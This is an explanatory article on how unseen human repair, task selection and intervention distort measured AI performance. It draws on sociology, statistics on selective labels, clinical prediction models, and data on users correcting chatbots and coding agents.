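# Hidden human repair of deployed AI and how it distorts estimates of what the AI can do

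## What is human repair of AI, and why does it go unseen?

Human repair of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to make an AI system's faulty output usable, or to keep its faults from causing problems. Much of this work takes seconds and leaves no record. It can distort estimates of what an AI system can do, because people tend to judge capability by results, and those results can include a person's work as well as the machine's. Sociologists described this kind of repair decades before the current generation of AI, and the clearest example involves a pocket calculator.

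Suppose a person who is 69 inches tall wants that height in centimetres. The person multiplies 69 by 2.54, the number of centimetres in an inch, on a calculator that shows 175.26, and reads the result as 175 cm. The extra digits are not useful because height at that precision changes with each breath and with the state of the hair. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, first gave this example in a 1990 book. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) uses it to argue against the common belief that calculators are better at arithmetic than their owners. Knowing how precisely to state a height is part of being good at arithmetic, and here the owner supplied that part without noticing.

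Nobody can say how much repair is going on without first specifying what the machine was supposed to do. The calculator's output of 175.26 was exactly right if the task was to multiply 69 by 2.54, but slightly wrong if the task was to state a height the way people do, in which case the user corrected it.

With that proviso, repair means anything a person does that turns a faulty or unusable AI output into an acceptable result, or keeps the fault from mattering. The term comes from the study of conversation, where it includes a listener using context to fill in a mumbled sentence. Collins extended it to machines in general. In the abstract of a 2013 conference talk, published by the software-testing site DevelopSense, Collins compares computers to artificial hearts. An artificial heart does not do quite what the old heart did, and the body compensates, as society does for computers. Checking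 a program's parts is therefore not enough to establish whether it works in use, because that depends partly on the people around it.

Collins also made a stronger claim, that people could repair the output of machines but machines could not repair broken or incomplete human speech. One test was to translate into French the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small", where the translator has to know that "it" is the suitcase to pick the right gender. This claim has not held up well. Collins had already conceded in footnotes in 2021 that machines could solve about 90% of such puzzles, and Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants "startling improvements in language handling". Chatbots now routinely cope with misspelt and half-finished requests. The definition of repair still holds, since it never depended on machines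 being unable to repair human speech. Collins also notes in the 2024 paper that chatbots produce fabrications as fluently as facts, which suggests that some repair has become harder, because these errors are less conspicuous than the stray decimals on a calculator.

### Three forms of repair, and who does it

The simplest form of repair is correction, where someone changes the output. For example, a manager asks a chatbot to draft an email, notices that the draft puts Thursday's meeting on Friday, and fixes the day before sending it, so the recipient never sees the error.

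In charitable reinterpretation, the person leaves the output as it is but changes what they take it to mean. For example, a navigation app announces a left turn a few metres too early, beside the entrance to a car park. The driver assumes it means the street just beyond, and arrives on time. This counts as repair only when the person's reading leads to an acceptable result. It is close to simple tolerance, which repairs nothing. In the user study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a medical student laughed off a chatbot's mistake over investing advice with the words "It isn't supposed to be reliable," but this did not improve the advice.

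Routing around happens before the AI produces any output, when a person keeps a task away from it because they expect it to fail. For example, an assistant might use transcription software for one-to-one interviews but take notes by hand when six people are talking over each other. The software's record will look good partly because it leaves out the harder conversations.

Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism behind routing around. In a preregistered experiment with 577 people, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI diagram generator that was made to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on easier or harder tasks. People who saw more errors used it less but, to the researchers' surprise, errors on easy tasks did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment therefore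 does not show that people withdraw the particular tasks the system is worst at. It is also uncertain whether people withdraw work after errors outside the laboratory. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, participants who felt that AI had enlarged what they could do in life did not use it noticeably less after errors, including consequential ones. People who keep using AI this way have to catch the errors in some other way or accept them.

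The people who do this repair fall into four rough groups. Users are the largest. Frontline staff calibrate and troubleshoot the systems their employer has installed to keep them working. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Fox and colleagues that named this work "patchwork". Operators on a vendor's payroll step in to do ghost work, which is paid human work that keeps a seemingly automatic service running out of its users' sight. Annotators label data and grade outputs to supply the ground truth, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. Some annotators also fix live output.

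### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed how far charitable interpretation can go. In the late 1950s, he invited students to try what they believed was a new approach to psychotherapy. Each student asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, and commented on each answer before asking the next question. The answers were random, but the students still found advice in them. One asked whether to come to school every evening after supper to study, was told no, and reported that the counsellor was against studying at school. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* recounts that when an answer contradicted an earlier one, students decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose, or they reinterpreted the earlier answer.

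In 1967 and 1968, Garfinkel worked at Harvard with ELIZA, a program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that picked keywords out of a typed sentence and returned a stock phrase or a question built around them. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and several early users believed that it had real insight into their lives. Weizenbaum called this delusional thinking. Garfinkel's unpublished research on the program, which *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs from his archive, points to a different explanation. ELIZA could not do its part in a conversation, so users did "extra work" to make sense of its replies, and the effort made the exchange feel more satisfying. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) likewise argues that the program could not give meaning to anything, and that its users supplied the meaning through the same interpretation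 that people rely on all day.

If ELIZA's users were deluded, as Weizenbaum thought, telling them the truth about the program should have cured them, whereas it should have made little difference if they were using ordinary conversational skill, as Garfinkel's account suggests. Some of the staff in Weizenbaum's own office knew that ELIZA was a program and still asked for time alone with it, which is slight evidence for Garfinkel. But we can't tell from a few anecdotes how often people do this elsewhere, especially since ELIZA's counselling set-up encourages users to read meaning into the replies.

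Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, also described what the machine detects and does in such an encounter. For a study published in 1985, she filmed people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. In one session, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The instructions on the display were to put all their originals in the feeder. They put in only page one, as they would have on an older copier. The sensors registered a document, and the machine printed four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the display. It showed that the copies were ready, which seemed to confirm this, so she loaded page two. The program's next step required an empty feeder, and the copying stopped.

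Suchman set out her transcripts in columns, one for the user actions that the machine could register and another for those it could not. Nearly everything that would have revealed the trouble in this session is in the second column: the spoken question, the other pages in the user's hand, and her idea of how copiers work. Successful sessions also depended on things the machine could not register. An instruction to insert "all" the originals works only because each user fits it to a particular document, and the copier's sensors register only the result. Chatbots receive much more than those sensors did, since people type whole sentences to them, but they still can't register what a user does with an answer after copying it into a report.

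Onlookers are not much better than the sensors at detecting human repair. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible in itself. We see it through indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the context. One of their cases is domestic work, where the household treats the person doing it as a "non-person". With AI, the indicator is usually a finished text, decision or journey. This shows that the work was done but not whether a person or the AI did it, and the product's name suggests it was the AI.

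### Why it goes unseen

Much repair is invisible even to the person doing it. Garfinkel called such practices "seen but unnoticed", and rounding 175.26 to 175 is an example. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Star and Strauss's article appeared, notes that practitioners are not always aware of their own expertise and how it works. So a survey that asks people how often they correct an AI will probably miss the most practised corrections.

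Logs of chatbot conversations are a poor record of human repair. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 exchanges and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the chatbot's 2024 answers with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. The user may have fixed the answer elsewhere, missed the error, or given up, and the log looks the same in each case, so an invisible failure is not necessarily a repair.

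How many failures are visible in the log depends heavily on the user. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent users, who push back and refine more. The most fluent users also had more recorded failures overall, so a company that counted complaints could easily conclude that its product worked best for beginners.

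Repair also goes unseen because it is no one's official job. An office that buys software to write its meeting minutes has no post for correcting them, so whoever spends ten minutes fixing the names will record that time, if at all, as writing minutes. Star and Strauss's point about indicators applies to the timesheet, since the employer can see the minutes but has no category for the work of correcting them.

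Finally, sellers have little reason to look for hidden repairs. A vendor that subtracted its customers' repairs from its success rate would publish a lower number than a competitor that left them in. Direct evidence that vendors reason this way is thin. Collins complains that in AI the hyping of products too often takes precedence over criticism from inside the field, and mentions that GPT-3's maker refused to let two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, test the model, so they had to get access unofficially. This is one scholar's judgement and one incident from around 2020. The words used to describe AI may also hide some of the repair unintentionally. As Çögenli notes, Sarkar argued in 2023 that describing AI use as "collaboration" can obscure human labour and who deserves credit for it.

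### Standalone and assisted performance

Human work around an AI system is not always misleading. Under declared oversight, an organisation assigns a named person to check the output and tells others that it has done so. For example, a radiologist may correct an AI-drafted report before signing it, and nobody is misled if the hospital presents the report as the work of a radiologist using AI. The same correction becomes hidden repair when a vendor quotes the accuracy of the signed reports as the accuracy of its software.

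Building a system is also different from repairing its output. Engineers design and debug the system, and annotators label the examples it learns from. This work changes the system itself, so its benefits should count as part of what the system can do. Repair corrects a single case and leaves the system unchanged, so the same error can happen again. Some corrections do both, because developers train the next version on them. Such a correction is repair for the version that made the error and part of building the version that learned from it.

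Standalone performance is how often the AI succeeds on a defined set of tasks with no human help. Assisted performance is how often the AI and the people around it together succeed on those tasks. If software drafts 100 letters, 80 of them fit to send, and staff fix another 15, standalone performance is 80% and assisted performance is 95%.

Some economic theory already includes this distinction. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm in which a project can succeed through the AI alone or through the AI and a worker together, and fails only if both fail. The model also allows for workers who misjudge how capable the AI is. In the model, human help can only raise the success rate. But people also overrule correct answers, so the AI can perform worse with human help than alone.

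Assisted performance is the right measure for many purposes. An office deciding whether to buy the letter-writing software wants to know how many good letters it will send with its own staff correcting the drafts, and the answer is 95 in a hundred. If the office mistakenly attributed that 95% to the software alone and moved the staff to other work, it would start sending out 20 bad letters in every hundred instead of five, even though the software had not changed.

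## How does repair distort measured performance?

The letter-writing office mistook the joint result of its staff and software for the result of the software alone. The difference between the two depends on how many bad drafts the staff fix and how many good ones they ruin, and can be calculated with a short formula.

### A simple model

Let *a* stand for standalone performance, *q* for the repair rate (the share of wrong outputs that people catch and put right) and *c* for the spoiling rate (the share of right outputs that people turn into wrong results). A task ends well if the AI was right and nobody spoiled its output, or if the AI was wrong and somebody repaired it. Assisted performance, *S*, adds up those cases:

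*S* = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

In the letter-writing office, *a* was 0.80. The staff fixed 15 of the 20 bad drafts, so *q* was 0.75, and they spoiled none, which gives the 95%. The figures in this table are also invented:

| | *a* | *q* | *c* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.912 |
| Same AI, busier reviewers | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.852 |
| Better AI, laxer reviewers | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.912 |
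| Very good AI, reviewers who meddle | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.946 |

The AI gets 800 of every 1,000 outputs right. Attentive reviewers fix 120 of the 200 wrong outputs and spoil 8 of the right ones, which leaves 912 good results. If the reviewers get busier and catch half as many errors, the success rate drops by six percentage points. Anyone watching only that rate might report that the AI had got worse, although it had not changed.

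The better AI with laxer reviewers also reaches 91.2%. A system that was right only 13% of the time would reach it too if people fixed 90% of its errors. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (*S* − *q*)/(1 − *c* − *q*), so nobody can work out the AI's own success rate from the assisted rate without knowing how often people fix its errors and how often they spoil its correct answers. An organisation can estimate the repair rate by planting known errors and counting how many its staff catch.

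Repair also makes systems look more alike than they are. With *q* at 0.60 and *c* at 0.01, a 10-point improvement in the AI raises assisted performance by only 3.9 points, because reviewers were already fixing most of the errors that the better system avoids. A 10-point decline likewise lowers assisted performance by only 3.9 points, which an office could easily attribute to a bad month.

Subtracting *a* from *S* leaves (1 − *a*)*q* − *ac*, so people improve on the AI only when (1 − *a*)*q* exceeds *ac*, that is, when they repair more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. In the last row of the table, out of every thousand outputs, they fix 15 of the 50 wrong ones but spoil 19 of the 950 right ones, so the result is slightly worse than leaving the AI alone. These reviewers are 15 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one, and they would improve any system that was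 right less than about 94% of the time. But this system's right outputs outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small spoiling rate can ruin more outputs than the reviewers repair. The assisted figure then understates what the AI can do, as also happens in some experiments with real people.

The model is crude. It treats every result as either right or wrong, takes the set of tasks as given, and treats *q* as a fixed property of the reviewers, though people may well check less carefully once they trust a system.

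### Keeping hard tasks away from the AI

Suppose an office has 100 tasks, of which 70 are easy and 30 are hard, and its AI succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If the staff give the AI every task, it gets 63 easy tasks and 12 hard ones right, or 75% overall. If they have learned to do the hard tasks themselves, it gets 63 out of 70 right, or 90%. If they withhold only half of the hard tasks, it gets 81%. Nobody has corrected any outputs, so the cause of the increase would not appear even in a perfect log of corrections.

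A similar effect probably contributes to a large gap between AI performance in tests and in real use. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that its model Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks, measured by the time a person would need for them. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the report, lists the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. That length is about 2 hours on a fixed set of tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is about 3.5 hours for work sent through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly by businesses, and about 19 hours for conversations on the Claude.ai website.

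Anthropic attributes this to people bringing Claude tasks they expect it to manage and breaking long tasks into smaller steps, with feedback along the way. Choosing the tasks is routing around, while the feedback may include a good deal of repair, and the three figures do not separate the two. The way success was judged also matters. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had Claude itself assess the transcripts, and a transcript does not include an error that the user found the next day. The 19-hour figure is therefore not a measure of how long a job this model could do unattended, and the 2-hour figure is closer to its standalone performance.

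Selection can also make an AI look worse. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that users pick its strongest class of model, Opus, for tasks that pay higher wages. Paying Claude.ai users chose it 4 percentage points more than average for coding and 7 points less for tutoring. If the higher-paid tasks are harder, comparing raw success rates in use makes the better model look worse than it is, because it gets the harder work. In the invented office, a model that succeeded on 60% of the hard tasks would be much better at them than the existing one. But if the staff gave it only hard tasks, its recorded success rate would be 60%, against 90% for the existing model.

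Statisticians have studied a closely related problem called selective labels. A label here is the outcome used to check a prediction, and it is selective when an earlier human decision determined whether anyone would see it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. Once a judge has detained a defendant, nobody can learn whether that person would have turned up for trial. Courts can therefore use only released defendants to check a program that predicts attendance. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes an earlier medical version of the problem, the "verification bias" that Begg and Greenes wrote about in 1983. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test that would show whether a diagnosis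 was right.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the officer had refused an application that the AI would have approved. D'Amour explains that the data can therefore only place limits on the AI's own performance, one by assuming that all the missing loans would have been repaid and the other by assuming that none would have been.

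The same reasoning applies to the 100 office tasks. If only the 70 easy ones are on record, the AI's success rate on the full set could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. That range includes the true rate of 75%, but a longer record of easy tasks would not narrow it, because its width equals the share of tasks that people withheld.

Similar tasks that people did hand over can show how the AI would have done on the withheld ones only if the records contain whatever people went by when they chose. An assistant might keep a recording away from the transcription software because the room echoed, and that information is probably in no database. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who may see things that the data leave out, and its analysis can only narrow the answer to a range. Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach,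 called contraction, uses differences in leniency between decision-makers, since the lenient ones reveal outcomes that the strict ones hide. The office equivalent of a lenient decision-maker is a colleague who gives the software everything. Offices also have an advantage over courts, because the withheld tasks usually still exist and somebody can run the AI on them later.

### Silence counted as success

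Companies that use chatbots for customer service often track the "containment rate", the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human agent. LiveChatAI's *Chatbot Containment Rate in 2026* gives an example in which 250 of a week's 1,000 conversations go to a person, so containment is 75%. According to the page, most analytics tools by default count a customer who asks one question and closes the tab as contained.

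Suppose that 200 of the 750 contained customers left because the chatbot's answer was useless. The chatbot then solved at most 550 of 1,000 problems, or 55%. Some of the 200 will have phoned the company, and others will have searched the web or asked a relative. If they got their answer that way, a person repaired the chatbot's failure, but the dashboard still counts those chats as successes for the chatbot.

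Wonderchat's *Containment Rate* (2026) describes containment as a measure of cost avoidance rather than customer outcome. Ada, which also sells customer-service AI, calls containment "actually deeply misleading" when customers leave because the chatbot failed them. These companies may have their own measures to promote, but we don't need to trust them on this point, because the formula doesn't include whether the customer's problem was resolved.

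Containment rate can also understate a chatbot's performance. As a book chapter published by Manning points out, not every transferred call is a failure. A bot that recognises a report of fraud and passes it straight to the right person has done its job, but the transfer lowers its containment rate.

Any measure that relies on complaints can miss failures, since most of the failures Potts and Sudhof found drew no overt reaction from the user.

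### Corrected outputs used as ground truth

An organisation that has been correcting an AI's output for a year has a lot of finished work, and it may well want to use this work as the answer key for testing the AI. Every error the reviewers missed would then be in the key as a correct answer.

If people change an output only when they repair or spoil it, the AI's original output matches the key when it was right and nobody spoiled it, or when it was wrong and nobody noticed. Measured accuracy is therefore *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). With attentive reviewers (*a* = 0.80, *q* = 0.60, *c* = 0.01), this is 87.2%, well above the true 80%. With the busier reviewers, who catch only 30% of errors, it rises to 93.2%. Careless checking therefore lowers the quality of the finished work while raising the AI's test score.

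Reviewers can also drift towards the AI's answers when no single answer is right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. One task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority view became the ground truth. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

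GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels on F1, a measure that combines the share of the right labels a system finds with the share of its labels that are right. A perfect score is 1. The same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labelers had seen Llama's suggestions. A researcher would also draw different conclusions about the conversations. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts according to the unaided majority and to 19 according to people who had seen GPT-4's list.

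Some of that increase may not be error. Unaided annotators had only low to medium agreement with each other, so their majority is an unreliable standard, and some suggestions may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, a language model picked up an Italian remark about food not looking vegetarian that human annotators had missed. Annotators in that study saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement, so they could take a second look without the model influencing their first. Schroeder and colleagues also used crowdworkers and a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might defer less to the suggestions.

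### Human time left out of the cost

A success rate does not include the time people spend on repair. Suppose a letter takes 10 minutes to write by hand, so 100 letters take 1,000 minutes. With the software, someone spends 3 minutes reading each draft and 10 minutes rewriting each of the 12 bad ones they catch. The total is 420 minutes, a saving of 58%. But if each draft takes 9 minutes to check, perhaps because it quotes figures that someone has to look up, the total is 1,020 minutes, and the office would have been quicker without the software. In both cases, the letters sent out are equally good and the vendor charges the same price.

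Customers can therefore raise the success rate through their own labour. If their staff spend twice as long checking the AI's output and catch more errors, assisted performance goes up, and the vendor can quote the new figure without having changed the AI.

People are also poor at guessing whether reviewing saves them time. Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would speed annotators up, but annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text took 78 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided annotators. The groups with suggestions had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference, but there was no sign that they saved time. Annotators who received suggestions still felt more confident in their work.

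Forecasts of AI's economic effects are sensitive to how they account for failures and repair. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut its productivity forecast roughly in half after looking at how often Claude fails in real use. An estimate that allows only for failures still leaves out the time people spend checking outputs that turn out to be fine.

### Correct warnings that look false

In the cases so far, human work mostly makes an AI look better than it is. It can also make an AI look worse, as in a well-studied example from hospitals. A model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, the staff act on the warning, the patient stays well, and the evaluation counts the warning as a false alarm. This is not repair, since the warning was right, but as with repair, the figures are distorted because they record what happened after people stepped in.

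In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described a paradox: the more a model and the treatment that follows it improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high score give fluids and hydrocortisone, and if these work, the blood pressure never drops.

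In a hypothetical hospital, a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who do deteriorate. Half of its warnings are right, and it catches 50 of 60 cases, or 83%. The staff treat everyone it flags and prevent deterioration in 30 of the 50. The hospital's records then show 20 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients and 10 among the rest. Judged by those records, only 20% of the warnings were right and the model caught 67% of the cases.

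Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found errors of similar size in simulations where the model did not change. When its warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of cases caught was off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of warnings that were correct was off by about 65%. They can correct for this by adding back the cases that treatment prevented, but they need a good estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can test this assumption.

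Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 critical care admissions at two American hospital systems to simulate retraining a model on recent data, the obvious response when a model seems to be getting worse. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that retraining could make a model worse because the new data include patients who looked very ill but did well thanks to the old model's warnings. A model trained on these data may rate such patients as safe.

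Excluding treated patients from the evaluation does not solve the problem either, because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, call the error from including treated patients outcome bias and the error from excluding them selection bias. They also show that pooling treated and untreated patients can lead a hospital to pick the worse of two models. Pooling puts a model at the greatest disadvantage when the patients it ranks as high-risk are the ones treatment helps most, and those are often the patients a hospital most wants to find.

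A falling score does not prove success, though, and a score can rise while the model's use causes harm. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now gives it only to those a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, so its measured accuracy rises. In this simplified setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, a change in accuracy can mean benefit or harm, depending on what the hospital did before and whom it now treats.

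Doctors can also make a warning model look better than it is by spotting illness first. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used sepsis model from the health-records company Epic, using data on 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. It measured the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had already ordered a relevant test or treatment by the time the patient met those criteria. For predictions made before any such order, the result was 0.47.

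Part of that last drop may reflect how little data the hospital had on a patient so early in the stay. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model's data encode doctors' suspicion of sepsis, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Epic replied that other organisations using the same model with different workflows had published evidence that it improved patient outcomes. Both could be right, because an alert might prompt quicker treatment on a busy ward even if a doctor already suspected sepsis. Better outcomes would then be good evidence that the model and staff work well together, but would not show that the model can detect sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

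## How much do users correct chatbots and coding agents?

Where nobody has planted errors to measure the repair rate, the best evidence is a record of people objecting to what an AI did. Programmers leave the fullest records. Many now work with coding agents (AI programs that read and edit a project's files and run commands) and type their objections into the same window as their requests.

The finished code is much less informative. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that a commit, the unit in which developers save their work, holds only the end result, so it is hard to tell whether a developer supervised the agent closely or edited its code. This can distort comparisons between agents. By 20 October 2025, projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had accepted 86.6% of the changes submitted through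 OpenAI's agent Codex and 63.2% of those submitted through GitHub's own agent, Copilot. But developers using Codex tend to fix problems in private before submitting, whereas those using Copilot often fix them in public, in draft submissions. Leaving out the drafts raises Copilot's rate to 93.1%.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of developers' sessions with coding agents. As updated in September 2026, the dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 public projects. The developers had all installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session alongside the code, and had agreed to make the logs public. They are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project, so programmers at a bank, for example, might behave quite differently.

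About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those sessions, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back after it had finished on another 45.7%, so they intervened on about half of all prompts. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question on only about 3%, far less often than in Anthropic's data on agent autonomy. Users pushed back about as often in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, as in other sessions.

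The log records interruptions directly, but the pushback figure comes from a small AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read each prompt and the session up to that point and judged whether the user was pushing back. Two of the researchers did the same for 90 prompts and agreed on 85. The model matched the researchers' agreed answers on 79 of 100. If it is wrong as often across the whole dataset, the true pushback rate could be as low as about a quarter of prompts, if it mostly wrongly labels prompts as pushback, or as high as about two-thirds, if it mostly misses pushback. If the two kinds of mistake cancel out, the published figure is about right.

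### Error correction or a change of mind?

Programmers revise as they go, and a request for a change does not prove that anything was wrong. The labelling instructions exclude some of this ordinary iteration. For example, asking the agent to turn a button blue does not count as pushback, and neither does a question or a new task. But the "correction" label covers three quite different things, which this table separates:

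| Label | Example | Sign of an error by the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure report | "it's still crashing" | Usually, though the fault may be older than the agent's work |
| Rejection | "put it back the way it was" | Often, but people also reject code that works |
| Correction of a mistake | "you changed the wrong file" | Yes |
| Correction supplying information | A technical detail about the project | Only if the agent could have found it out |
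| Correction changing the request | "on second thought, skip the tests" | No |
| Not pushback | "good, also add unit tests" | No |

The 45.7% figure combines every row of the table except the last. A cautious reader might count failure reports as errors and rejections as probable errors, but leave corrections undecided until someone separates the AI's mistakes from cases where users changed their minds.

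Some evidence suggests that users changing their minds account for only a small share of corrections. Baumann and colleagues had another model classify whole sessions by how the user behaved. Users switched goals partway through in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent pursues it. However, the model's labels matched the researchers' on only 69 of 100 sessions, and each session gets a single label, so a user who changed their mind about one small feature would not show up in these figures.

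Users' taste probably affects pushback too. The pushback rate reached 74% for work on the look and layout of user interfaces, where people often work out what they want by seeing versions they dislike. Interruptions are similarly ambiguous. Almost 15% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although that step makes up only about 0.1% of what agents do. A user who stops the agent there may have spotted a bad plan or thought of a better one.

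Even if every prompt were labelled correctly, the pushback rate would not measure repair, because it is the share of prompts that contain pushback rather than the share of errors that get fixed. A user can report the same bug five times without getting it fixed. In one session that scored 10 out of 100 for success, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

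Errors that nobody notices produce no pushback. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan code for known security weaknesses and found 0.47 new ones per thousand lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the committed code. A single rule about automation scripts produced a third of all findings, so the gap may be a poor measure of serious weaknesses. But users pushed back about as often in both kinds of session, so they missed the extra weaknesses even while frequently correcting the agent.

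### What happens to the agent's code

Only 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Users deleted or left out about 30%, and agents overwrote another 8%, typically after a user had pushed back. Users rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. Programmers in these sessions seem to make repairs mainly by discarding code or telling the agent to redo it, so a manager who looked for hand-made edits would find very few.

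Programmers discard experiments and temporary tests as well as faulty code, so a deleted line was not necessarily wrong. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions and found that 92 had not come back in the commit in any form. A larger share of code survived in vibe-coding sessions (65.0%) than in sessions where people and agents both contributed code (55.9%). They note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny.

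The survival figure was only 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, released in April 2026. Agents may have improved since then, but the users and the mix of tools also changed, as the number of projects rose from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The later figure also covers only the 48% of sessions whose lines the researchers could match unambiguously to particular commits.

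Despite the pushback and discarded code, most sessions ended reasonably well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each session's overall success from 0 to 100. The mean was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. These scores do not seem inflated, since the researchers' own ratings of 100 sessions averaged 78.3. But 50 is a low bar, because under the scoring guide a session in the 50s or 60s has at least one significant part unfinished or a known defect.

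These scores are compatible with the pushback because they measure the agents' performance with users' help. Under the guide, a session loses marks when users have to repeat themselves, but how it ends counts for a lot, and by then the user has usually had several chances to correct the agent. Sessions average about 13 prompts, so intervening on half of them means about six interventions per session. We can't tell from the logs how these agents would have scored if their users had typed one request and then left them to work alone.

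The dataset probably also omits the worst sessions. If a developer abandons everything the agent did, there is no commit, and the session is never recorded. Baumann and colleagues estimate the possible effect by scoring such sessions as zero. If users had abandoned 10% of all sessions, the mean score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. At 20%, the mean would be 58.6, and the share of sessions scoring 50 or more would fall from 87.5% to 70%. At 30%, the mean would be 51.2.

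Nobody knows the real share, for much the same reason that a lender can't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Scoring a session zero because the user threw away its code may also be too harsh, since the user can still learn from it what is wrong with their program.

### Chatbot failures that draw no complaint

Programmers can run the code and see it fail, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a poem usually can't test the answer that way. This probably explains part of the contrast between SWE-chat and Potts and Sudhof's study of chatbot conversations, where most failures drew no overt reaction. Among the ten most common subjects in their data, software development was the most strongly associated with failures that users visibly reacted to.

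Their conversations come from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish what they typed. Of the 100,000 conversations, all in English, 63% were labelled as containing a failure. Users showed no visible reaction in 79% of failures, reacted in 12%, and reacted to some problems but not others in the remaining 9%. In conversations with more than one user message, the share with no visible reaction was 50%.

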